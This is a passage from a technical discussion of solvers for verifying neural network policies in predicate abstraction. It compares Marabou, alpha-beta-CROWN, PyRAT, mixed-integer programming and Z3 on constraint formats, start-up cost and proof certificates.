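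Many tests also reduce to a form that these verifiers handle well. If the predicates and guard only set bounds on single variables and the update adds a constant, the target's bounds can be rewritten as bounds on the state before the move. For the move by a from {0, 1} to {2, 3}, these bounds leave only x = 1. Constraints that compare two variables are harder to express. The competition's original property format, VNN-LIB 1.0, did not support linear constraints in general. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports them and allows several networks in one query. Leaving out a constraint that the tool can't express is safe in a relaxed test, but it allows more false transitions.

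Applicability filtering is a better reason to keep Marabou. In the competition, each property is a list of alternatives, each a list of constraints that must all hold. For a label with 16 operators and three conditions per guard, this form produces the 43 million combinations that Vinzent and Hoffmann worked to avoid. Marabou accepts the 16 disjunctions directly. A mixed-integer program can also express them, with extra binary variables.

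Start-up time could also cancel the gain. Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN on trivial networks. Restarting it for each of ten thousand transition tests would take more than 15 hours, so the tool would have to keep running between queries. Marabou has the further advantage of producing proof certificates, which let others check a verdict independently. PyRAT's developers addressed one source of wrong verdicts, floating-point rounding, by designing its bounds to remain valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

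Mixed-integer programming looks like the natural candidate for the exact test because it handles integers natively, runs a single search, and did well on the two-layer CMARS policies, which are smaller than the largest Racetrack policy. But it may save little time, since branch and bound around Marabou was only slightly slower in the 2022 experiments than Marabou without any exact test. To make a large difference, a mixed-integer solver would also have to be faster than Marabou on the relaxed queries. Z3 remains a good choice for the tests without the network, which are small and benefit from its exact arithmetic.

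It is still unclear whether any of these changes would help in policy predicate abstraction. The studies by Vinzent and colleagues from 2021 to 2026 all use Marabou for the network queries. Jain and colleagues measured a replacement, but for tree ensembles, where Veritas beat both Gurobi and Z3. The results of Zangooei and colleagues suggest trying several solvers on the same queries, but their queries are not transition tests and have no integer state variables.

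Even a faster solver would leave a large gap in network size. The largest Racetrack policy has 5,065 parameters. The larger Pensieve network has about 20 times as many, VGG16 about 27,000 times as many, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, about 35 million times as many. The verified policies are comparable in size to small controllers for computer networks and devices, and far smaller than the models behind current AI assistants.
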